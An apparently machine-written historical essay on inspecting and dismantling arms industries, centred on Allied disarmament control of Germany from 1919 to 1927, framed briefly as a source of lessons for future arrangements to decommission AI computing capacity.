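# Inspecting and Dismantling Arms Industries to Prevent Rearmament, and What It Teaches About Decommissioning Computing Capacity

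## What it takes to disarm an industry

Industrial disarmament means closing or removing a state's means of making weapons, as distinct from the weapons it already holds. Since 1919 the victors of wars, the United Nations Security Council and the parties to several treaties have attempted it in Germany, Japan, Iraq, Syria, North Korea, Iran and elsewhere. They sent foreign inspectors into factories, oversaw the destruction of machinery or its conversion to civilian use, and then tried to keep the owner from rebuilding it. Some researchers now propose similar arrangements for AI chips, the specialised processors that developers use to train and run advanced AI models, though no treaty yet limits them.

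A state whose weapons are confiscated can replace them if it still has the factories, tools and engineers. When the First World War ended, the arms industry of the Ruhr was undamaged and in German hands. The German General Staff could have used it to rearm quickly, according to *From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner, 1992), a United Nations study of how victors controlled the arms of defeated states.

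### Stocks and production capacity

Stocks are the weapons in the depots. Inspectors can count them, and destroying them is permanent. Production capacity is the plant, tools, materials, designs and skilled people with which a state can make more. In a hypothetical artillery shell factory, the plant is the halls, furnaces and power supply, and the tools are the presses that forge the shell bodies and the lathes that cut them to size. The materials are steel and explosive, and the designs are a set of drawings. The skilled people are workers who know, for example, why a particular press cracks one shell body in ten.

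Some parts of an arms industry are much easier to destroy than others. A demolition crew can bring down the factory hall and cut up the presses. Steel has many civilian uses and can be replaced quickly. Anyone can copy a drawing in minutes, and nobody can prove that no copy remains. Engineers can take other jobs, and inspectors can interview them, but they keep what they know. Disarmament therefore targets mostly buildings and machines, and some capacity always survives. Tanner thinks the illegal training of German troops in the 1920s mattered less for the later rearmament than the industry's continued research, development and testing, which preserved designs and skills.

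What the inspecting side gets for its trouble, then, is delay. How much delay depends on what it does to the plant.

### Putting a plant out of use, and knowing that it stays so

Dismantling means taking apart, destroying or removing production equipment so that nobody can use it again in the same place. At the shell works, a crew would cut the presses into scrap or ship them abroad. Conversion means switching the plant to permitted civilian production, so that the same presses forge railway axles and the workers keep their jobs. Owners prefer conversion, but it leaves the presses and the people who run them in place, so the plant could go back to making shells.

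Disablement puts a plant out of use in a way its owner can reverse in months or years. For example, inspectors might remove the drive motors from the presses and lock them in a storeroom. Disablement is quick and cheap, and a government that doubts the other side's promises may accept it even if it would refuse demolition, because it could still restore the plant if the other side broke them.

Much of the machinery in a weapons plant is dual-use, meaning it can make both permitted and forbidden goods. A lathe that cuts shell bodies can also cut pump housings. Destroying all such machines would cripple civilian industry, but sparing them all would leave much of the weapons capacity in place. The usual solution is to let some machines stay under conditions. Johan Molander, who led a fact-finding mission to Iraq for the UN inspectors, recounts in Tanner's volume that the government had to ask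 in writing to keep such equipment, and that the inspectors would refuse any military use of it, even a permitted one.

Inspectors can only check machines against a list. That list is the baseline declaration, in which the inspected state first sets out its sites, equipment and stocks, for example three factories, twelve presses and forty lathes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, distinguishes between a declaration's correctness and its completeness in its 2022 safeguards glossary. Inspectors can test correctness fairly easily by going to the factory and counting the lathes, but completeness means that there are no others anywhere in the country.

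An undeclared site is a place with relevant equipment or stocks that the state left off its declaration, such as a disused brewery with lathes in the cellar. The IAEA counts closed-down facilities and facilities under construction as undeclared if the state had a duty to report them and did not. This is sensible, because a government could use a mothballed or half-built plant to cheat. A poor baseline also does lasting damage. Germany demobilised and disposed of many weapons after 1918 before any Allied inspector arrived, and the two sides then argued for years about how many there had been.

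Once the inspectors have a reliable list, they need continuity of knowledge to keep it reliable. This is an unbroken record, from seals, cameras and visits, of where equipment is and what it does. If the camera outside a storeroom of drive motors fails for six weeks, the inspectors can count the motors, and they have lost little if all of them are there. If the camera fails in a hall where dual-use lathes are running, the inspectors can confirm that the lathes are still there but not what they made in the meantime.

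### The timing condition

All this buys safety only if somebody can act on what the inspectors learn before the factory is working again. Reconstitution time is how long a state would need to restore forbidden production after deciding to do so. The condition on which every regime depends is then:

reconstitution time > time to detect + time to decide + time to respond

The timeline starts when the state decides to rebuild, which may be long before anyone notices. Detection ends when the inspecting side has evidence it believes. In the decision stage, governments argue about what the evidence means and what to do. The response is whatever stops the rebuilding or offsets it, such as a cut in supplies, an air strike or the other side's own rearmament.

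American officials have long used a version of this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has treated an agreement as effectively verifiable if it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. This standard implicitly includes the time to decide in the time to respond, but decision time should be a separate term, as some numbers will show.

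The following figures are invented. Inspectors have dismantled the presses and lathes of the shell works. To start again, the state would need 18 months to obtain new machine tools, 10 to assemble and train a crew, 8 to refit the hall, 5 to secure steel and explosive, and one to find the drawings. If it can do all of these at once, reconstitution takes as long as the slowest task, 18 months. (Flattening the hall as well would look impressive and add nothing, unless a new hall took more than 18 months to build.)

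Inspectors visit every two months, and each visit has an even chance of revealing the work. The first visit comes on average one month after the work starts. Inspectors miss the work once on average before they find it, which adds two months, so the average time to detection is three months. For an interval *T* and a chance *p* per visit, the average is *T* × (1/*p* − 1/2). Detection can take much longer, since there is a one in sixteen chance that inspectors find nothing on four visits in a row.

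If the governments take three months to decide and six to respond, the total is 12 months against 18, and the regime works with six months to spare.

Suppose next that inspectors are stationed permanently in the factory and detect the work within one month. The governments, however, disagree about whether the violation is serious, one of them wants a trade agreement, and the decision takes 13 months. One plus 13 plus six makes 20 months, which is two months too late even though detection was three times as fast as before. If the governments never decide, the arrangement fails however quickly the inspectors detect the work and however much of the industry has been dismantled.

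Hidden equipment also breaks the condition, by shortening reconstitution. If a full set of presses and lathes is hidden in the brewery cellar, the machine tools need two months instead of 18. Training the crew becomes the slowest task, and reconstitution falls to 10 months. The original sequence of detection, decision and response is then too slow, because it takes 12 months.

Nuclear inspectors work with much tighter figures. The IAEA estimates a "conversion time", the time needed to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. For plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, the estimate is seven to ten days; for pure compounds of these materials, one to three weeks; for the same materials in spent reactor fuel, one to three months; and for low-enriched uranium, three to twelve months. These figures assume that the necessary workshops already exist and that their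 staff have practised the process. The agency uses them to set how quickly its inspectors must be able to detect a diversion, so that governments have time to act before the conversion is complete.

Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the American arms control agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it also expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. As *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) explains, Iklé separated "restorative" measures, which put the military balance back where it would have been without the agreement, from punitive ones, which leave the violator worse off. If the injured side will only restore the balance, a government can gain by cheating unnoticed and loses nothing if it is caught. Iklé also doubted that the injured side would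 keep up its sanctions, because it might come to care more about other policies.

Roberts adds a reason why deciding has become slower since Iklé wrote. When many states belong to a treaty, a violation usually threatens only a few of them. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's. States must also decide whose evidence to believe, and some of America's allies had stopped trusting what it told them. Edward Ifft, in a working paper for Deep Cuts, a group of arms control specialists, calls the response to violations probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

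### Imposed and agreed disarmament

A disarmament regime can be imposed, through a defeat or a Security Council order, or agreed by treaty. The inspected state negotiates and signs such a treaty, usually in return for limits on others or some other benefit. Whether a regime is imposed or agreed affects nearly every term of the timing condition.

Tanner gives several reasons why imposed regimes are rarer than one might expect. Fighting destroys much of the loser's armament. Some wars are too limited to give the winner enough control over the loser to impose a regime. After the Falklands War, for example, Britain had neither the power nor the wish to restrict Argentina's forces. And a victor who occupies the whole country, as the Allies did in Germany in 1945, does not need a separate agreement about its weapons.

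Victors find arms control attractive when a war stops before they have destroyed the loser's war machine and they do not want to keep fighting. In 1918, occupying all of Germany would have meant heavy Allied losses, and revolution there threatened to spread. In 1991, occupying Iraq would have exceeded the Security Council's mandate and alarmed Arab governments, and the United States worried more about Iraq falling apart than about it rearming. In both cases, the victors used inspection instead of advancing further. Tanner describes another use of arms control, in which the victors let the loser rearm slowly under supervision, as they did with West Germany.

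Victors who chose inspection because they did not want to occupy the country may still not want to occupy it when inspectors report a violation, and the inspected government can work that out. Its officials also have little reason to help, which makes detection slower. They did not choose the limits, which bind nobody else, and hiding a lathe may even be considered patriotic. Tanner (1993) goes further in *Postwar Arms Control*, arguing that the coercive character of these regimes prevents them from becoming lasting agreements and finding that most armed conflicts do not create conditions favourable to lasting arms control.

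Under an agreed regime, a state has something to lose by cheating, often including its own right to inspect the other side. It could also argue over the terms before signing, which a defeated state cannot do. According to SIPRI's *Verification*, the first serious American–Soviet dispute over disarmament, in 1946, was about how the controls would relate to the elimination of nuclear weapons rather than the amount of inspection.

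Serge Sur, who wrote the conclusion to Tanner's volume, is less sure that the legal form decides the matter. He suggests that imposed regimes may fail because they are too punitive, or because they aren't punitive enough and leave the loser with the means to throw off its obligations and the victors without the means to enforce them. He thinks disarmament lasts when it fits the security needs of the state concerned, as that state sees them, and that an imposed regime can grow into an agreed one. This seems right, but it is hard to apply in advance, because the best evidence that a regime suits a state is that the state keeps to it.

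The statistical evidence is inconclusive. *Arms control agreements*, a quantitative study from the University of Rochester, compares "peace" and "war" treaties and finds that both held military spending down for about three years, after which states began building up again. There were fewer serious disputes both before and after the "peace" treaties were signed, so some of the apparent advantage of agreed disarmament may come from calmer relations between the states that agree to it. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* finds that agreements between rival great powers were more likely to fail if the parties had not delegated tasks to a separate body, which either type of treaty can provide for.

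The main attempts since 1919 include both types and several mixtures of them.

| Case | Legal basis | Inspectors | Destroyed, removed or limited | How control ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1919–1927 | Treaty of Versailles, imposed | Inter-Allied Military Control Commission | Surplus arms; arms plants closed or converted | Allies withdrew the inspectors despite known violations |
| Germany and Japan, from 1945 | Surrender and occupation | Occupying powers | Arms plants and some heavy industry | Western powers changed course in the Cold War |
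| West Germany, 1954–1986 | Modified Brussels Treaty, agreed | Western European Union agency | Limits on production | Members lifted the last conventional limits |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Security Council order | UN commissions and IAEA | Chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes | Inspectors left in 1998, returned in 2002 and left before the 2003 invasion |
| US and Soviet missiles, 1987–2019 | INF Treaty, agreed | Each side inspected the other | Ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range | Inspections expired in 2001; the US withdrew in 2019 |
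| Chemical weapons plants, from 1997 | Chemical Weapons Convention, agreed | Treaty organisation (OPCW) | Declared plants destroyed or converted | Continues |
| Syria, from 2013 | Same convention, plus a Security Council order | OPCW and UN | Declared chemical stocks and plants | Continues, after long disputes over the declaration |
| South Africa, from 1989 | Own decision, then the Non-Proliferation Treaty | IAEA, after the fact | Nuclear weapons and the means of making them | Ordinary nuclear inspection continues |
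| Libya, 2003–2004 | Own decision after talks with the US and Britain | US, British and international teams | Nuclear equipment and designs shipped out | Ordinary nuclear inspection followed |
| North Korea, 1994–2009 | Two sets of agreements | IAEA and US experts | Plants frozen, later disabled | North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and 2009 |
| Iran, from 2015 | Agreement with six powers, endorsed by the Security Council | IAEA | Centrifuges put in storage; a reactor core disabled | The US left in 2018; Iran then exceeded the limits and cut access |

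## Allied inspectors in German factories, 1919 to 1927

Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles on 28 June 1919. Part V cut the German army to 100,000 men and gave Allied officers the right to enter any factory in the country. Tanner notes that governments at the time generally thought such inspection incompatible with sovereignty. The Allies expected the work to be over by 31 March 1920, but they did not withdraw their inspectors until 31 January 1927.

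### What the treaty required of German industry

The U.S. State Department's *Chapter II.—Armament, munitions and material (Art. 164 to 172)* prints the rules on production, Articles 168 to 172, with notes on how the Allies applied them. Article 168 allowed Germany to make war material only in factories that the Allied governments had approved, and those governments could restrict the number. All other establishments for the "manufacture, preparation, storage or design" of arms had to close within three months of the treaty taking effect, so the rule applied to design offices as well as factories. The arsenals also had to dismiss their staff.

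Article 169 gave Germany two months to surrender its surplus weapons "to be destroyed or rendered useless", along with "any special plant intended for the manufacture of military material" beyond what the reduced army needed. Article 170 banned the import of arms and their manufacture for export. Article 171 banned the making or import of poison gas, tanks and armoured cars, as well as materials specially intended for making gas. Article 172 gave Germany three months to tell the Allies how it had made its wartime explosives and poisons, though German chemists would still know how to make them.

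How much machinery Article 169 covered depended on the word "special". A press that could only forge shells was special plant, but a heavy lathe that bored gun barrels in 1918 and could bore propeller shafts in 1920 probably wasn't, and the treaty had no rule for it. The works where it stood might have to close under Article 168, but that would leave the lathe intact.

### The inspectors and their powers

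Articles 203 to 210, in the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*, required Germany to carry out the disarmament clauses itself, "under the control of Inter-Allied Commissions". Germany also had to supply the labour and materials for demolition and pay the inspectors' expenses. The inspectors could go "to any point whatever in German territory" as often as they thought desirable. The German government had to tell the military commission where its depots and arms factories were, and the commission then took delivery of surplus material and supervised its destruction.

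In a gun works, German workmen did the demolition while an Allied officer watched and kept count. If the manager locked the gate, the officer could not force it open. *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), a study for the American arms control agency, notes that the commissions' work was closer to the French *contrôle*, which means checking and auditing, than to the English "control". When the commissions met a refusal, they had to ask higher Allied bodies for diplomatic pressure or sanctions.

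The Allies set up separate commissions for land, sea and air disarmament, each with its headquarters in Berlin. The Control Commission, which handled land disarmament under the French general Charles Nollet, answered to an Allied military committee at Versailles under Marshal Ferdinand Foch. Foch's committee advised the Conference of Ambassadors, a weekly meeting of Allied ambassadors in Paris. The Allied heads of government made the major decisions.

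France had the most influence on the Control Commission. The United States never ratified the treaty, and French officers took the places reserved for Americans. According to Tanner, France then had four of the nine votes, Britain two, and Belgium, Italy and Japan one each, so France and Belgium could together outvote the other three. In 1923 the ambassadors changed the voting rule from majority to unanimity, which gave British officers a veto, and the Commission's work slowed considerably.

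Article 203 also confined the commissions to clauses with a time limit. Burns and Urquidi report 23 such limits, covering only about half of the military conditions. The duties to close arms works and surrender special plant had deadlines, but the bans on arms exports, tanks and gas did not, and nobody was sure whether the inspectors, the ambassadors or eventually the League of Nations should enforce those bans. The treaty's drafters expected inspectors to supervise a single reduction and then leave, and gave much less thought to who would notice if a factory resumed arms production.

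### A baseline that came too late

The treaty came into force only on 10 January 1920, more than six months after it was signed, mainly because of uncertainty about what the United States would do. Some trial inspections had already begun on 15 September 1919. Tanner reports that the German government had asked for them, hoping to limit the whole process to three months.

Under Article 208 and the practice that developed around it, the inspectors were to collect German declarations of sites and quantities, check them on site, receive the surplus and watch its destruction. They were then to identify the factories that could go on making arms for the small permitted army and ensure that the rest destroyed or converted their plant. The delay made the declarations hard to verify. By January the German army had largely demobilised, hundreds of thousands of weapons had passed to civilians, and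 German officials claimed to have destroyed other material that no Allied officer had seen. The inspectors therefore had no agreed figure for what Germany had held in November 1918.

The Allies spent years trying to reconstruct that figure. In August 1921 Foch's committee complained that the Control Commission still lacked full lists of the armaments that had existed at the armistice. In September 1922 the Allies made those statistics one of five conditions for ending full military control. Their list in January 1925 did not include the complaint, but that June they again demanded documents on weapons stocks, and also on production.

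The damage was probably smaller for factories. A foundry with a rail siding and several thousand workers could not easily be moved, and its neighbours knew what it had made during the war. But a firm could remove its best machine tools in 1919 and truthfully declare the rest in 1920.

### Which machines to destroy

Part V never defined war material, and the ambassadors left the definition to the inspectors. General J. H. Morgan, a British member of the Control Commission, wondered whether the term covered a field kitchen, an ambulance or a lorry, and whether a forged ingot of gun steel was already a weapon before anyone had bored and rifled it. Nitrogen compounds could become fertiliser or gunpowder. In 1920 the naval inspectors found a firm building conning towers for submarines, supposedly for a Dutch customer. They called the work a breach of the ban on constructing submarines, but Burns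 and Urquidi find the charge tenuous because a conning tower for export is only part of a submarine.

Rifles caused particular trouble because German firms could make them for hunters. General Francis Bingham, the British president of the Commission's armaments branch, recalled that his officers had issued a ruling on the difference between sporting and military rifles, but he conceded that "the machinery for manufacturing the two is practically the same". A firm that switched to sporting rifles therefore complied with the ruling but kept the capacity to make army rifles.

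The Allies also had a financial reason to spare equipment, since anything they scrapped could not be sold to help pay reparations. In February 1920 the peace conference invited the Reparation Commission, which collected Germany's war debts, to sell war material that would otherwise be destroyed. The inspectors were to pick out whatever manufacturers could use for purely industrial purposes. In June 1922 the ambassadors made concessions on vehicles, railway equipment and tools. By the end of that year, according to the U.S. State Department, sales of converted war material had brought in almost 45 million gold marks.

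Conversion therefore became normal practice, although Article 169 provided only for destroying plant or rendering it useless. In the House of Commons, a member named Woolcock asked what qualified a body of soldiers to depart from the treaty by converting plant (Hansard, 1921). The war secretary, Laming Worthington-Evans, replied that all special plant beyond Germany's authorised needs "has been or is being destroyed" or made useless for war production, and he put plant capable of peacetime production in a separate class. This was a reasonable reading of "special plant", but it meant that more versatile machines were more likely to survive, and those were the ones a rearming government would want.

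The Commission tried permanent supervision at Essen, where Krupp had its gun works, by stationing eight officers in the city to watch the main arms factories. The German government objected that the right to visit "as often as they think desirable" did not allow inspectors to stay permanently, but Foch decided they would stay. Bingham reported in June 1920 that the only definite violation of the disarmament clauses he could name was the manufacture of 77-millimetre guns at Essen.

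Krupp began to demolish its large gunmaking plants only on 20 October 1925, more than five years after the treaty's deadline for closing unauthorised works. Allied officers living in the town could see the plants every day, but the Allies decided what to do about them in Paris and London, where they were also arguing about reparations, the Rhineland and each other's intentions.

### Obstruction and informers

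Article 206 required Germany to attach a representative to each commission, and the government set up a liaison organisation that went well beyond this. Its officers were supposed to accompany the inspectors and help them gain access, but Burns and Urquidi describe how they often obstructed inspections instead. A liaison officer would say that he needed higher authority to answer a question, or would delay a visit because a crowd might harass the inspectors. Sometimes he didn't appear, and the man in charge of the factory could then refuse entry because no German official was present.

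The naval inspectors complained in May 1920 that liaison officers were complicit in concealing war material. They saw an improvement in June, but by January 1921 obstruction had grown so much that destruction was, in their words, "once more almost at a standstill". A later newspaper account, TribLive's *what arms inspections wrought*, adds that liaison officers warned sites before a visit and that arms moved secretly between depots. Inspectors found 600 barrels for 105-millimetre guns hidden in a single plant in Saxony, apparently behind false walls.

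Violence was rare. Crowds stoned Allied vehicles at Ingolstadt on 24 October 1922 and at Passau on 22 November, and Germany paid a fine. Bingham, a British officer in the Commission, said that apart from these incidents the work had gone smoothly, and he gave the Germans some of the credit. Morgan, another British officer in the Commission, disagreed. According to *Disarming Germany* (Patea & Waverley Press, 1925), he found the German authorities making things as difficult as possible after five years of work. Because inspectors' views differed so much, the Allied governments could find one to support almost any opinion they already held.

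Where officials would not help, the Commission paid private citizens. An informer who led inspectors to hidden material received up to 2.5 per cent of its value, with a limit of 10,000 marks per case, but only if the inspectors found it. The money came from funds that the German government had to advance. At the full rate, a find worth 400,000 marks reached the limit, and a larger one earned the informer nothing more.

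Tanner repeats the Commission's claim that 20 million denunciations gave it a nearly perfect information system. That number is hard to believe, because it implies one denunciation for every three of Germany's roughly 60 million inhabitants, and about 600 for each visit the Commission made. The figure may be a clerical error or a boast. It is plausible that the Commission received a great many tips, and tips matter because they can lead inspectors to undeclared sites.

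It is uncertain whether the inspectors missed much inside Germany. Burns and Urquidi report that, according to research in captured German documents, the Commission uncovered all the significant infractions of 1920 to 1922. They add that people who violate treaties may not leave written records of it. The Commission had no access to the work German firms and officers were doing in the Soviet Union.

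### What the Commission counted

Estimates of the staff's size differ. General Nollet gave 337 officers and about 700 enlisted men for the Control Commission. Tanner gives 291 officers and 88 interpreters, and elsewhere about 400 officers for land, sea and air together. That total is hard to reconcile with Burns and Urquidi, who give 258 officers for the air commission at its start and 236 for the naval one in August 1921. Time's *Momentous Transition*, written when control was ending, gives a figure of some 200 Allied officers over seven years. Some of the differences come from timing, since the air commission was down to 70 officers by August 1921. Morgan thought the staff was far too small for the job.

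Tanner counts 33,381 control visits in 39½ months of active inspection, about 28 a day. TribLive gives 7,000 factories under supervision. If every visit had gone to a factory, and none to a barracks or a depot, each factory would have received fewer than five in the whole period, or one about every eight months. If each visit had an even chance of revealing forbidden work, the average time to detection would have been about a year. Inspectors did not spread their visits evenly, and they also had the permanent post at Essen and the informers, so they watched a big gun works much more closely than this, though they may have watched a small workshop in Thuringia less closely.

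The weapons totals also vary. Tanner takes some from the *New York Times* of May 1922. Another newspaper report, also titled *Disarming Germany*, describes the results after more than four years of work. The longest list comes from Adolf Hitler's speech of 16 March 1935, which the State Department reproduces in its notes to Article 169.

| Source of the figures | Rifles and carbines | Machine guns | Artillery pieces | Aircraft |
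|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 1922, in Tanner | 5,855,000 | 104,000 | not given | 13,383 |
| *Disarming Germany* | 4,500,000 | not given | 33,000 | not given |
| TribLive | not given | 87,240 | 33,384 | not given |
| Hitler, 1935, in U.S. State Department | 6,007,000 | 130,558 | 59,897, including loose barrels | 15,714 |

Hitler had a reason to prefer high numbers, since he brought back conscription on the day of the speech and wanted to show that Germany had disarmed thoroughly. Part of the gap in artillery exists because he counted barrels. But every source describes an enormous destruction of stocks.

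His list has one entry for production equipment, 2,500 machines of the former war industry. That is about one machine for every three of the 7,000 factories TribLive reports. The list covers what Germany delivered to the commissions, so it may omit presses that workmen broke up on site, and the true number could be several times higher. Still, he was trying to impress his audience with German sacrifices, and even mentioned 1,240 field bakeries, yet he could find only 2,500 machines to include.

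The U.S. State Department puts the cost of inspection at 28.8 million gold marks, made up of 21.8 million for the Control Commission, 3.8 million for the naval commission, and 3.1 million for the air commission and its successor. Tanner puts it at more than 38 million by 1924. Both figures are modest, and both are less than the sale of converted war material brought in.

### Good faith, bad faith and the threat of occupation

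At San Remo in April 1920, the Allied leaders agreed that Germany was missing its deadlines but disagreed about why. Francesco Nitti, the Italian prime minister, said they could either accuse the German government of bad faith or accept that it faced real difficulties, and he favored the second explanation. Germany had just been through an attempted coup and an uprising in the Ruhr, its main industrial region. David Lloyd George, for Britain, did not doubt the German government's good faith, but Alexandre Millerand, for France, did, and he saw no point in another conversation with people he believed had constantly lied.

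Burns and Urquidi explain why the right response depended on whether the Germans were trying to convert their factories or cheating. If they were trying and failing, an unconverted factory was a temporary delay that called for an extension, and heavy sanctions would punish the government for things it couldn't help. If they were cheating, the same factory was evidence that Germany meant to keep its military power, and an extension would only give it more time. Both positions were consistent, and each government could reconcile almost any inspection report with its own.

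Before a conference at Boulogne in June 1920, the heads of the Control Commission's three branches gave differing assessments of Germany's willingness to disarm. Bingham believed that the German government and people wanted to carry out the disarmament clauses quickly, though some of the military would exploit any loophole. The head of the fortifications branch reported passive obstruction that seemed well calculated to cause delay. The head of the branch dealing with troop numbers thought that the government had made an effort. Foch's draft statement accused Germany of bad faith, but Lloyd George objected, and the leaders agreed on the phrase "lack of goodwill" instead.

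*The Treaty of Versailles, German Disarmament and the International Order* (2023) finds that British and French authorities also disagreed about the purpose and focus of disarmament, and that this shaped the Control Commission's work. For France, Tanner argues, inspection was one way to contain a country that would stay dangerous even under a democratic government. French officials therefore had reason to keep the inspectors in Germany after they had finished their list. Britain wanted a limited operation that would end and let Germany join the League of Nations as an equal, so its officials had reason to bring the inspectors home before the list was finished.

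France and Belgium favoured sanctioning Germany by occupying more of its territory, while Britain and Italy preferred diplomatic pressure. One compromise came in Paris in January 1921, when Lloyd George kept a threat to occupy the Ruhr out of the official note to Germany and the delegates agreed to leak the threat to the press instead.

On 5 May 1921 the Allies jointly sent the London Ultimatum, which threatened to occupy the Ruhr unless Germany accepted their demands on disarmament and reparations. Germany accepted, and in August Foch's committee reported that the army was down to 100,000 men, that Germany had destroyed the designated arms and that it had disclosed how it made explosives and chemicals. This is good evidence that a threat works when all the Allies support it.

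It worked less well on factories. The same report said that German firms had delayed conversion "under various pretexts" and that renewed production of war material remained a danger. Converting an arms works takes longer than handing over rifles, which a government can do in a few months once it decides to. Conversion also costs the owner money, and it is easy to dispute when it is complete.

### The Ruhr and the general inspection

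By the summer of 1922 the Allies were ready to reduce their presence. That spring they had replaced the air commission with a small Committee of Guarantee, which needed German permission for most of its inspections. On 29 September they offered a similar arrangement for land and sea if Germany met five conditions, including converting certain factories and supplying the missing armistice statistics. The Germans answered that they had fulfilled most of the treaty and that any further supervision belonged to the League.

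In January 1923, French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr because Germany had failed to deliver reparations. The occupation had nothing to do with disarmament, but the German government responded by refusing to cooperate with any inspection that included French or Belgian officers. Inspectors from the other countries made three visits without them. The British then agreed not to continue alone, and inspections stopped for the rest of the year. Apart from two visits in January 1924, which met with some violence, the Control Commission was idle until September 1924.

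Inspectors thus lost about 20 months of continuity of knowledge. Tanner concludes from the episode that military force made German compliance worse. That conclusion seems too broad, because a joint Allied threat, the ultimatum of 1921, had made Germany give way. The inspections which that threat had supported stopped when two of the Allies occupied German territory over another quarrel and against British wishes.

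The Allies needed most of 1924 to resume inspections. The Germans offered a final inspection limited to the five conditions, under a new body with less authority. In May the Conference of Ambassadors refused control by the League and gave Germany 30 days to submit to a general inspection, which Time reported would last three or four months. French voters had meanwhile voted out Raymond Poincaré's government, and his successor, Édouard Herriot, joined the British in promising to withdraw the Commission once Germany had met the five conditions. Germany accepted the inspection on 30 June, the last day allowed.

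According to Time, Chancellor Wilhelm Marx agreed that year to a resumption of control, with three reservations. He wanted a month's pause for public anger to subside, the inspectors to begin with factories, and the general inventory of armaments to come as late as possible. Inspectors would want the inventory first, because it would be their baseline.

The general inspection ran from 8 September 1924 to 25 January 1925. The inspectors made almost 800 visits in the first six weeks and, by Tanner's count, more than 2,000 in all. They met few serious incidents but much passive resistance, especially in the defence ministry. On 5 January the Allies announced six continuing violations. Germany had re-created its General Staff under another name and was training short-term recruits. Many factories remained unconverted. Germany had also not surrendered all its surplus material, demilitarised its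 police or passed the laws that the Allies had demanded.

Tanner cites an estimate that Germany had complied in 95 per cent of cases. The estimate counts every case equally, so a correctly emptied depot has the same weight as a gun works left intact. The remaining 5 per cent included the staff who would plan a larger army and some of the factories that could equip it.

The Allies used the findings to postpone withdrawing their troops from the northern zone of the Rhineland, around Cologne, which was due under the treaty on 10 January 1925. The Germans complained, with some justice, that nobody had told them which factories or depots were at fault. When a British member of parliament asked in March how many munition factories were still at work in Germany, Worthington-Evans replied, according to Hansard (1925), that it would be inadvisable to say while the Allies were still considering the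 report.

The Allies' detailed note reached Berlin on 5 June 1925. It listed 13 violations, made up of several dozen specific charges, including factory conversion. The Allies warned that the violations together would allow Germany to rebuild an army on the principle of "a nation in arms". In its own report, which the Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925) summarised a few days later, the Commission accused the Germans of deception and of secretly holding surplus arms. The Allies also offered in the note to leave the northern zone if Germany corrected the violations, and said they could then withdraw the Commission.

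Foch's committee had identified the unconverted factories as a danger in August 1921. The Allies raised them again in September 1922, January 1925 and June 1925. In terms of the timing condition, detection was finished by 1921 at the latest, but deciding and responding took at least another four years. Germany did not start mass-producing arms in that time, so the delay did the Allies less harm than it might have, though they had no guarantee of that in 1921.

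### Locarno and the withdrawal

Relations improved quickly in the second half of 1925. France evacuated the Ruhr in July and August. Germany appointed a general to work with the Control Commission, Krupp started its demolitions, and in October the European powers negotiated the Locarno agreements, in which Germany accepted its western frontiers. On 23 October the German government sorted the Allied demands into those it had met, those it would meet by 15 November, those whose execution it could assure by that date, and those that raised "special difficulties".

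Foch's committee, which had seldom given Berlin the benefit of the doubt, now reported genuine efforts by Germany. It listed the General Staff, the police and secret military associations as unsettled subjects, but no longer listed factories. The Allies had accepted German assurances about the factories, including some about work still to be done.

The Allies had delayed leaving Cologne to press Germany to disarm. British troops began to leave the city on 30 November 1925, and the Allies completed the evacuation of the northern zone on 31 January 1926, but kept troops in the rest of the occupied Rhineland. They could no longer use the delay as a sanction, and disarmament made poor progress in 1926. Inspectors reported that Germany was modernising fortresses on its eastern border, and complaints about arms exports resumed. Germany nevertheless joined the League of Nations that September.

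The British wanted to end the inspections and proposed a minimum programme in November. France asked for permanent supervision of the Rhineland under the League, but gave up when Germany and Britain opposed it. On 12 December 1926 the governments signed a protocol in Geneva that set the date for the inspectors' withdrawal. The U.S. State Department's *Section V.—General articles (Art. 211 to 213)* notes that the Allies and Germany had settled more than half of the hundred-odd questions open in June 1925, and that they left fortifications and war material to further diplomatic talks. By the same account, those talks ended in an agreement on 31 January 1927, the day the Commission dissolved. Burns and Urquidi, however, say that the fortress question was still open when the inspectors left.

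Morgan, who had spent years on the inspections, bitterly called the withdrawal the price of Locarno. The sequence of events supports him, since the Allies knew of violations and left because they valued their new relationship with Germany more than enforcement. It is harder to say whether leaving was foolish, because keeping the Commission would have meant stationing several hundred officers in a country that was now a fellow member of the League, when the British government wanted them out.

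From then on the Allies relied on Article 213, which required Germany to assist any investigation that a majority of the League's Council ordered. The League had been preparing for this since 1924. Any member government could bring information to the Council, which would appoint a commission of experts if it thought an investigation was justified. At least three experts of different nationalities would take part in any local inquiry. The rules gave them wide rights of entry and search, but Germany, Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria, the countries subject to investigation, never gave the assurances of cooperation that the Council requested.

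Inquiries on request replaced routine visits. Inspectors no longer toured the factories, so a government that wanted an investigation had to find evidence by other means and then persuade the Council to act. The rules had one real test, in Hungary. On 1 January 1928, Austrian customs officers at the border station of Szent-Gotthard seized five carloads of machine-gun parts from Italy, labelled as machine parts. Three of Hungary's neighbours asked the Council to intervene. The Council could not establish where the parts were going, and in June it passed a resolution of regret. It never investigated Germany, which by then was a member of the Council.

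## How Germany evaded control and rearmed, 1920 to 1936

The Allied inspectors could enter any factory in Germany but none outside it, so the German army sent its most sensitive work abroad. General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the army from 1920 to 1926, paid for much of this work with money he hid from the government. In September 1922 he wrote that ministers should not take part in his dealings with the Soviet Union, or even know of them officially. But Burns and Urquidi report that the leading members of every cabinet in the 1920s knew, at least in general terms, what the army was doing, and that some helped.

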